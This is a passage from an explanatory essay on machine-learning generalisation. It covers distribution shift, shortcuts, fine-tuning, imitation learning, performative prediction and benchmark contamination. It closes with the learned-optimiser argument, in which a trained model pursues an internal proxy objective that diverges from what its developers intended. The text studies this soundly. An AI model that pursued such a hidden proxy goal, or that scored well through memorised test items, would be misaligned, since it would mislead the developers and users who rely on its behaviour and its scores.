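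The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the family can reach, and h\* is the model that reaches it. The proof of the bound combines three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree on the target. That rate is at most ½ · d higher than the rate at which they disagree on the source. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

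Suppose a filter errs on 7% of source emails, the best classifier for telling source emails from target emails is wrong 45% of the time, and λ is 4%. Then ½ · d is 10%, and the filter errs on at most 7% + 10% + 4% = 21% of target emails.

Similar inputs don't guarantee low error on the target, because λ can still be large. If two people receive identical mail but each wants exactly what the other calls spam, d is zero, but any filter's error rates for the two people add up to 100%. λ is then 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Developers can't estimate λ without labels from the target, so they have to assume that some model does well on both the training data and the target.

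Training lowers only the first term. If it cuts the source error from 10% to 7%, the bound falls by three percentage points, but the target error may rise. Ben-David and colleagues also studied minimising a weighted sum of the source and target error rates when developers have many source labels and a few target ones. In a test on classifying opinions in text, a well-chosen weighting did better than training on the target examples alone. This also counts against the best-choice claim, since the target examples come from the distribution used for evaluation.

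### Shortcuts

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a correlation in the training data that may not hold later. The word "george" in Spambase is one example. Suppose "george" appears in all of the good training mail and none of the spam, and the rest of the text also separates the two classes perfectly. A filter that looks for "george" and a filter that reads the rest of the text then have the same training and test error. More mail from the same source would not show a difference between the filters, but another person's mail would.

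D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A task is underspecified when models with equal scores on familiar data behave differently on new data. Which model a developer gets can depend on something as arbitrary as the random starting weights. The same ambiguity arises when several goals would have produced the same behaviour in training.

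Models that are equally accurate on familiar data can differ greatly on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, taken from the Camelyon17 data set. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

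Some training methods are designed to avoid shortcuts. One of them, invariant risk minimisation, is meant to find a rule that works equally well in several training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares it with ordinary training on a text task in which a cue involving actors correlates with the label.

| Test condition | Ordinary training | Invariant training |
|---|---|---|
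| Cue absent | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

The model from ordinary training has the higher average over the three conditions, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss how much that model depends on the cue. Which model is better depends on how often the cue will be misleading in use, and the developer can't learn that from the training data.

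Training on examples where a shortcut fails can have a similar drawback. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that process images and text on increasing numbers of cases where a familiar correlation is misleading. Their accuracy rose on misleading cases of kinds they had not seen, but fell on ordinary images.

Training objectives designed for unfamiliar data have not reliably improved on ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for learning from several domains at once on seven data sets. Carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation, which minimises average loss on the training data, matched or beat the best of them.

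Developers also struggle to detect the problem without new labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from unlabelled examples, and finds that they fail where shortcuts are strong. Matton and colleagues try to remove shortcuts from a language model after training. Their method uses another model to rewrite each input with the shortcut changed, then averages the predictions across the versions. They prove that the right weights for this average depend on the training distribution, so in general nobody can work them out from the trained model and unlabelled test data. But their method for choosing among several sets of weights performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on data without the shortcut.

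### When full fine-tuning does worse

A method that gives lower error on familiar data can give higher error on shifted data, even when no obvious shortcut is present. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of adapting a pretrained image network. The network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer converts the features into an answer. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while linear probing keeps the features fixed and trains only the final layer.

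They tested both on six data sets that resembled the training data and ten that differed from it. In one of the ten, the networks learned from satellite images of North America and then classified images of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

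Full fine-tuning scored two points higher on familiar data and seven points lower on shifted data. Both methods still beat training a network from scratch, so training did not leave the model worse than an untrained one. But a developer who chose between the methods by their scores on familiar data would usually have picked the one that did worse after the shift.

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a linear model. In a small example of such a model, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced a perfect feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the final layer multiplies it by v, which starts at zero. In all the training examples, x₂ is zero.

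Linear probing raises v to 2, which gives the right answer for every input. Full fine-tuning adjusts both v and b₁ until v · b₁ = 2, and with very small steps it stops at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. It never changes b₂, because the slope of the loss with respect to b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is 0 throughout the training data. The fine-tuned model's predictions are perfect on the training data, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early does not help, because v is below 1.25 until the end of training.

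The remedy is to do linear probing before fine-tuning. In the same example, linear probing sets v to 2. The training loss is then zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In real networks the features are imperfect, so fine-tuning still improves them, but it starts from a point that needs less adjustment. On one data set of animal photographs, the combined method moved the features about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

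Other experimental results also support the explanation. Even when Kumar and colleagues used shifted data to choose the step size and stopping time, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing. As the theory predicts, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images further than those of shifted images, but only about 13% further. Full fine-tuning did better on two of the ten shifted sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to reproduce the original data closely. Full fine-tuning can also do better when the pretrained features are poor.

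### Does a better score usually carry over?

In many other comparisons, models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled both axes to spread out the scores near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. The table shows how much of the variation in accuracy on shifted data the line accounted for.

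| Training data | Shifted data | Share of variation (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection of similar photographs | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A re-collected test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

Accuracy usually fell after the shift, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Training for longer, adding examples and changing the settings all moved models along the same line relating accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it. For these shifts, training on the evaluation objective also improved performance on data unlike the training data.

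This is consistent with the fine-tuning result. Most of Miller and colleagues' models were trained only on the familiar data. Pretrained models sometimes followed a different line, as they did on the wildlife camera data, and linear probing preserves more of what a model learned in pretraining than fine-tuning does. Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, including Camelyon17 and some kinds of artificial noise.

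Later work found that the two scores can move in opposite directions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks on Camelyon17 for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern was clearer when they added a penalty that made the models rely on different features. They also found inverse patterns, to some degree, on four of five other data sets.

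Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the inverse pattern because of the models they compared. When Teney's team plotted only models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one chart, the pattern disappeared. A study that keeps only the version of each model with the best score on familiar data leaves out the versions that would have done better after the shift.

Noisy labels can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines handwritten digits whose colour is weakly correlated with the label, and satellite images. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, one rose as the other fell because the models fitted the wrong labels exactly. On the satellite images, stopping training before the models did this made the two accuracies rise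 together again.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

The shifts described so far came from outside the model, but a model can also cause one when its actions affect its later inputs. Suppose a model is trained to steer a car using recordings of a good driver. Almost every training example shows the car in the middle of the lane, so if the model lets the car drift towards the edge, it has no example of how to steer back.

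Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses a different action from the expert in a share ε of the situations that the expert meets. Then

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T² · ε

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the extra cost can reach the bound of 100² × 0.01, or 100, which is the highest cost possible. Suppose the learner always makes a mistake at the first step but would make none at the other 99 steps of the expert's path, so its error rate on that path is 0.01. If it cannot recover from that mistake, the cost is at its maximum at all 100 steps. If it instead had a 1% chance of such a mistake at every step, the average total cost would be about 37.

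The result is much better if training covers the situations that the learner itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + u · T · ε

where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 1. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u is as large as T, and the bound is 100 again.

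In DAgger, the learner acts and the expert says what to do in each situation that comes up. DAgger adds these answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. It outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. DAgger still trains on the expert's actions with an ordinary supervised loss, and the improvement comes from changing the examples.

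Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that plain imitation can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests if it uses the logarithmic loss. The sum of this loss over a demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner would have made all the expert's choices, so minimising it fits whole demonstrations. If the learner departs from the expert's path in a share p of runs, it does worse than the expert by at most T · p, whatever happens after the departure. The quadratic bound follows because p can be as large as T · ε. Foster and colleagues show that p has an upper limit that need not grow with T, so the error rate per step falls as the demonstrations get longer.

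For a finite set Π of candidate learners and n demonstrations, they prove that with probability 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8 · T · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the extra cost is at most 8.5 over 100 steps and at most 17 over 200 steps. Doubling the length doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it.

The result requires that the set contain the expert, that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. When the conditions hold, consulting the expert during training cannot, in general, improve on the bound. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not require more demonstrations. The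 results for generating text were similar but less clear.

Fine-tuning a language model on written answers is imitation of this kind, and researchers disagree about how well it generalises to new tasks. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which fine-tuned models memorised their training prompts and did worse on shifted data, while models trained by reinforcement learning improved on both familiar and shifted data. But it shows that, with suitable data, ordinary fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points to weaknesses in the earlier comparisons, such as short training, answers of uneven quality and small or early models. These findings suggest that the supervised objective does not by itself cause poor generalisation.

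Training a model on its own output may still help. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) reports that training a language model on tokens it sampled itself gave consistent gains over ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. Since the method samples one token at a time, the results do not show whether the model recovers better from a long run of its own mistakes.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

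A prediction can also change the data when people act on it. If a bank expects a customer to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study such cases. Write D(θ) for the distribution of the data once a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it helps to produce:

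PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

One of their examples can be restated in terms of an invented bank. Half of its applicants look risky (x = 1) and half look safe (x = −1). The model forecasts a default probability of ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx, where the last term is the effect of the forecast. The loss is the squared error.

Before the bank uses any forecasts, θ = 0.2 is exactly right. Once it uses them, the default rates change. Repeated retraining on the new data gives 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable because the model is the best one for the data it produces, but it does not have the lowest performative risk.

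| Model | θ | Forecast for risky applicants | Their actual default rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before use | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained until stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest performative risk | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The model with the best score makes exaggerated forecasts, which push risky applicants towards default and safe ones away from it. This makes both groups easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which fits the existing pattern, from steering, which changes the pattern. The lower loss here comes partly from steering, and most people would not want a bank to improve its accuracy by causing defaults.

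Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere) and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Under some further conditions, the stable model is also close to the one with the lowest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for a broad class of methods that update the model continually, namely those whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But a stable model can be a poor one, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods designed to find a stable model end at the highest performative risk.

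These effects are common, and according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), they arise whenever a prediction concerns people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also counts adversarial attacks among them, which would include the spammer's trick of adding "george" to every message.

Sometimes people use a forecast to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital's model correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 60% risk of a serious illness without early treatment, and treatment cuts the risk to 20%. The model will appear badly wrong when scored on what happens to the treated patients. If the hospital retrains it on those outcomes without recording the treatment, the new model will predict a 20% risk for similar patients, and doctors who rely on it may stop treating them.

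## Does training on a benchmark's task improve the model or only its score?

Developers of language models usually know which benchmarks will judge their models, so they can bring training closer to the test. Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Pens come in packs of 12. How many pens are in seven packs?" Developers can raise the score in four ways, on purpose or by accident:

- They train on the test items. The training data contain this question and its answer, 84.
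- They train on near-duplicates. The data contain a question about seven boxes of 12 eggs.
- They train on the same kind of task. The data contain thousands of other school word problems with worked answers.
- They reuse the test set. They keep all such questions out of the training data, but test many versions of the model and choose the one with the highest score.

Practising on thousands of word problems probably makes a model better at multiplication, while memorizing that the answer to one problem is 84 may not.

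### Training on the test items

Training on the test items can make a score almost useless as a measure of ability. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that researchers deliberately overfitted to benchmarks. These versions scored about 96% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far more capable model, scored 80.9%.

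Developers agree that test items should stay out of the training data, but this is hard to ensure when the data come from much of the web. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for direct evidence of test items in the training data of four public base models, which are pretrained models without later fine-tuning. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it keep writing after its answer, and compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions, and copied a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 85% of the questions and answers in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

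The study then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked items even if it had not seen them. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score of 3.7% almost certainly understates how well it can program.

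### Training on near-duplicates

Developers commonly remove training text that matches test items, but these filters miss reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. They looked for semantic duplicates in a 1% sample of the pretraining text for Olmo 3, an open model, and in all the data from its later training stages.

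They converted each piece of text into a list of numbers representing its content, and used these lists to find the pieces closest to each benchmark item. They then used a language model to identify the real duplicates among these matches. When checked against human labels, the model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates but missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate, so the counts are probably too low. The researchers still found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming contests. The best standard filter they tried would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

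To measure the effect on scores, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Where there were several kinds of semantic duplicate, it gives the result for the most effective kind.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
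|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Exact duplicates | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact duplicates | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

Training on exact duplicates of MBPP items came closest to pure memorisation, since it helped mostly with the duplicated items. On MuSR, the model improved just as much on items it had not seen in any form, so it must have learned something about that kind of problem. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization" because the gain did not extend to a related set of detective puzzles.

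The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they are real. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing gives about 24%, so those puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic tests science knowledge instead of logic, and about half of ZebraLogic's test items were already in Olmo's training data. MBPP had the most suitable comparison benchmark, HumanEval, and the gain from semantic duplicates did carry over to it. Part of the gain may also come from the worked answers that Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote for the fine-tuning data, as using a better teacher increased the gains.

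Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a realistic rate of duplicates in the training data. They estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each item in half of MuSR. On the other half of MuSR, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

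### Training on the same kind of task

Training a model on problems similar to a benchmark's breaks no rule, and developers do it openly. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) asked how much of the recent progress in language models this training explains. They compared 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They split the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after, because that is about when developers began to report including question-and-answer data in pretraining or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores.

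To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the value of log C at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

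They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data before testing them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on each benchmark. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar tasks.

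The researchers also created the gap themselves by fine-tuning older models on the task data. The fine-tuned models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models before fine-tuning. When both groups then received the same further fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

A change of format makes it unlikely that the newer models' lead comes instead from having memorised MMLU's questions. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. In the "cloze" format, it sees only the question, and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation. The table shows the newer models' lead in percentage points.

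| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models lost their lead in the cloze format, which they should have kept if they had memorised MMLU's answers or known more. They were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions, which also helped them on ARC and HellaSwag.

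Equal preparation changed two other conclusions. The improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its size. Some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly also became gradual. On MMLU, older models did no better than guessing until pretraining reached about 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. After further training on 64,000 examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A straight line in the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. Smaller models seem to have already had some of the relevant ability, but had not learned to use it in this format.

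### Why benchmarks disagree about which model is better

Unequal preparation may also explain why benchmarks of the same skill often rank models differently. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning each model on the benchmark's training data. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

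Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Without ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of pairs of models in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor, which rose with pretraining compute, explained 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that testing a model after fine-tuning measures its potential, while the usual test measures its performance as released. Someone who plans to adapt a model needs the first measurement, and someone who will use it unchanged needs the second. The models they tested had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. Fine-tuning before the test is also not always practical, because many benchmarks have no training data and some companies do not easily allow others to fine-tune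 their models.

The method also depends on suitable data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the training questions supplied with MMLU focus on reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. On reasoning tasks, the choice of training data can strongly affect which model scores higher. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training set.

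### Reusing one test set

A test set can also lose its value even if none of its items enter the training data. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 1,000 lists of answers chosen by coin toss. The best list will score about 52.6% by luck alone.

The developer can score much higher by using the scores to build a new submission, as *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes. The developer keeps the roughly 500 lists that scored above 50% and answers each question by majority vote among them. A kept list is right on only about 50.6% of the test questions on average, but the vote combines these small advantages and scores about 61%. On fresh questions, the vote would still be right half the time.

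For 1,000 models chosen before anyone sees a test score, the guarantee for finite sets is that every score will be within 3.6 points of its true value, with 95% confidence. This limit doesn't apply to the vote, because the vote depends on the earlier scores. With k submissions and n questions, the vote's advantage grows roughly as √(k/n), whereas the limit for models fixed in advance grows as √(log k / n).

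A test score can overstate a model's accuracy even when the analysis looks careful. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated examples with 10,000 input variables of pure noise and random labels. They kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and test sets and was large enough in both. A classifier built from the 500 strongest seemed to be over 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%, so comparing training and test scores would not have revealed the problem.

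Both papers propose ways to release less information. Dwork and colleagues report the training score if it is close to the test score, and otherwise report the test score with added noise. Blum and Hardt release a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in a real competition with 1,785 scored submissions, and suggest that people who only check whether a new model is clearly better in effect already follow this rule.

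Selective publication can distort a ranking even without such feedback. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and publish only the best. In a simulation, this allowed a weaker family of models to overtake a stronger one.

### New versions of old benchmarks

Researchers had good reason to fear that image classifiers had overfitted to test images that had been in use for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equivalent to losing about five years of progress.

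But the models' ranking hardly changed, as in the later comparison by Miller and colleagues. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If later models had owed their lead to repeated tuning on the old images, it should have shrunk on the new ones. It grew instead, so in this case years of competition on one test set had produced real improvements. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, because accuracies on ImageNet returned almost exactly to their original levels when they used only the easiest candidate images.

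Evidence from language models is less reassuring, because their training data may contain the test. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from public projects. The researchers renamed and reordered parts of each project and rewrote some of its code, without changing what the program did. For example, "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite". The models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On problems created after the models' release, the same changes did not lower the success rate, although the models needed more steps. The models therefore seem to have solved some of the older problems because they were familiar with the original code.

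*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar comparison on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code. Scores fell from 83.8% to 68.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though some of the altered tasks may be harder. Much of the models' skill was real, since both still solved most of the altered tasks and Kimi stayed ahead. But Kimi also showed signs of having seen hidden tests. In a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, it listed the four vocal ranges that the tests would check, though its instructions mentioned none.

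### A real skill and a misleading comparison

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practice on the test task to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better at running in those conditions, but their results were a poor guide to who would win at sea level.

Practice on a benchmark's task can also give a model a useful skill. Some older models that had been guessing on MMLU made double-digit gains after fine-tuning on questions from other benchmarks, as one would expect if training on an objective improves performance on it. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a stronger argument, that developers may be able to include every common task in training, so users would get good results even if the model generalised poorly to unfamiliar tasks. They describe the benchmark gains they studied as confounded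 rather than illusory.

The score becomes misleading when people infer something broader from it. The cloze results show that a buyer would have been wrong to take the newer models' seven-point lead on MMLU as a sign of greater knowledge. The purpose claim fails here because MMLU's designers meant to test knowledge, not skill with lettered options. The buyer could have found this out by changing the format or by giving every model the same practice. For models that outsiders can't fine-tune, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field on which the model already scores well above chance, which requires no training.

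## Does a model trained on an objective come to aim at that objective?

The failures of the purpose claim described so far concern what models do. The hospital's software predicted costs well but missed sick patients, and newer language models improved on MMLU mainly by getting better at answering with letters. Alignment researchers also ask what a model aims at. A model trained to imitate helpful answers might aim to be helpful, or it might aim at something else that usually leads to the same answers.

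A trained model might also pursue no objective at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. The paper uses the word "optimiser" only for a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The 58-parameter spam filter is not an optimiser in this sense, but a neural network could be one.

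Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a looser test. They attribute a goal to a model if it performs the corresponding task well in some setting, whether or not anything inside the model represents the goal. By this test, a model can have several goals during training, because the same behaviour can serve all of them.

### Two rules with the same training loss

The training loss may not show which rule a model has learned, as with the word "george" in spam filtering. Suppose developers train a model to recognise doors from two measurements, shape and redness. Shape, d, is 1 for door-shaped objects and 0 for others, and redness, r, runs from 0 to 2. In the training pictures, every door is bright red and nothing else is red at all. The model's score is w₁d + w₂r, the target is 1 for a door and 0 for anything else, and the loss is the squared error.

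The model scores pictures by shape alone when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and by colour alone when w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5. Both settings give zero loss on the training pictures and on any test pictures from the same source. But the first gives a blue door a score of 1 and a red box 0, while the second does the reverse.

Gradient descent from zero weights finds neither rule. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input, so w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁, and training stops at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. A blue door then scores 0.2 and a red box 0.8. If shape ran from 0 to 2 and redness from 0 to 1, the scores would be reversed. The loss is zero in both cases, so the difference in what the model responds to comes from the units of measurement.

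Hubinger and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for an agent trained to find doors in mazes where all the doors are red. The agent might learn to reach doors or to reach red things. If it learned to reach red things, then in a maze with blue doors it could navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door.

In their other example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the training objective depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can. The training data contain evidence that the objective depends on the lamp, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But training selects agents by their behaviour, which is the same for both, so this evidence need not affect which agent it produces.

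### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues generalise from such examples and distinguish two problems. The outer alignment problem is to close any gap between what developers intend and the training objective they choose. Training the hospital's software on costs would fail to solve it. If the trained model is itself an optimiser, it also has an internal objective, which may differ from the training objective. Closing that gap is the inner alignment problem.

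The argument also requires a reason to expect that training would produce an optimiser at all. A table that stores a separate answer for every input is not an optimiser. Large models and training methods that favour simple solutions make an optimiser more likely, because a search procedure can be a compact way of handling many situations. Penalties on computing time make one less likely. Gradient descent must also be able to reach the optimiser through a series of small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues call the conditions that lead to learned optimisers "very poorly understood".

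Suppose training does produce one, and suppose it always acts in the best way for its internal objective. Then the selection works like this:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[ O_train(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_internal(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π for its way of acting. The training objective, O_train, ranks models by how they act. The internal objective, O_internal, affects the ranking only through those actions, so internal objectives that lead to equally good actions in training rank equally.

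Proxies may even have an advantage over the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which produced humans who avoid pain and seek food instead of calculating how to spread their genes. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. A model whose internal objective includes useful proxies can skip such calculations and use more of its computation for planning.

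The difference matters once conditions change. A robot that aims to get dust into its vacuum cleaner will clean floors well in training, but it may later vacuum up the soil from a potted plant. Another robot might aim to minimise the amount of stuff that exists, and clean only because it wrongly believes that vacuuming dirt destroys it. That robot would stop cleaning if it learned that the dirt still exists.

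The argument is theoretical and mostly about reinforcement learning, and Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy. If developers could prevent training from producing optimisers, the inner alignment problem in this sense would not arise.

### Goals that generalise wrongly

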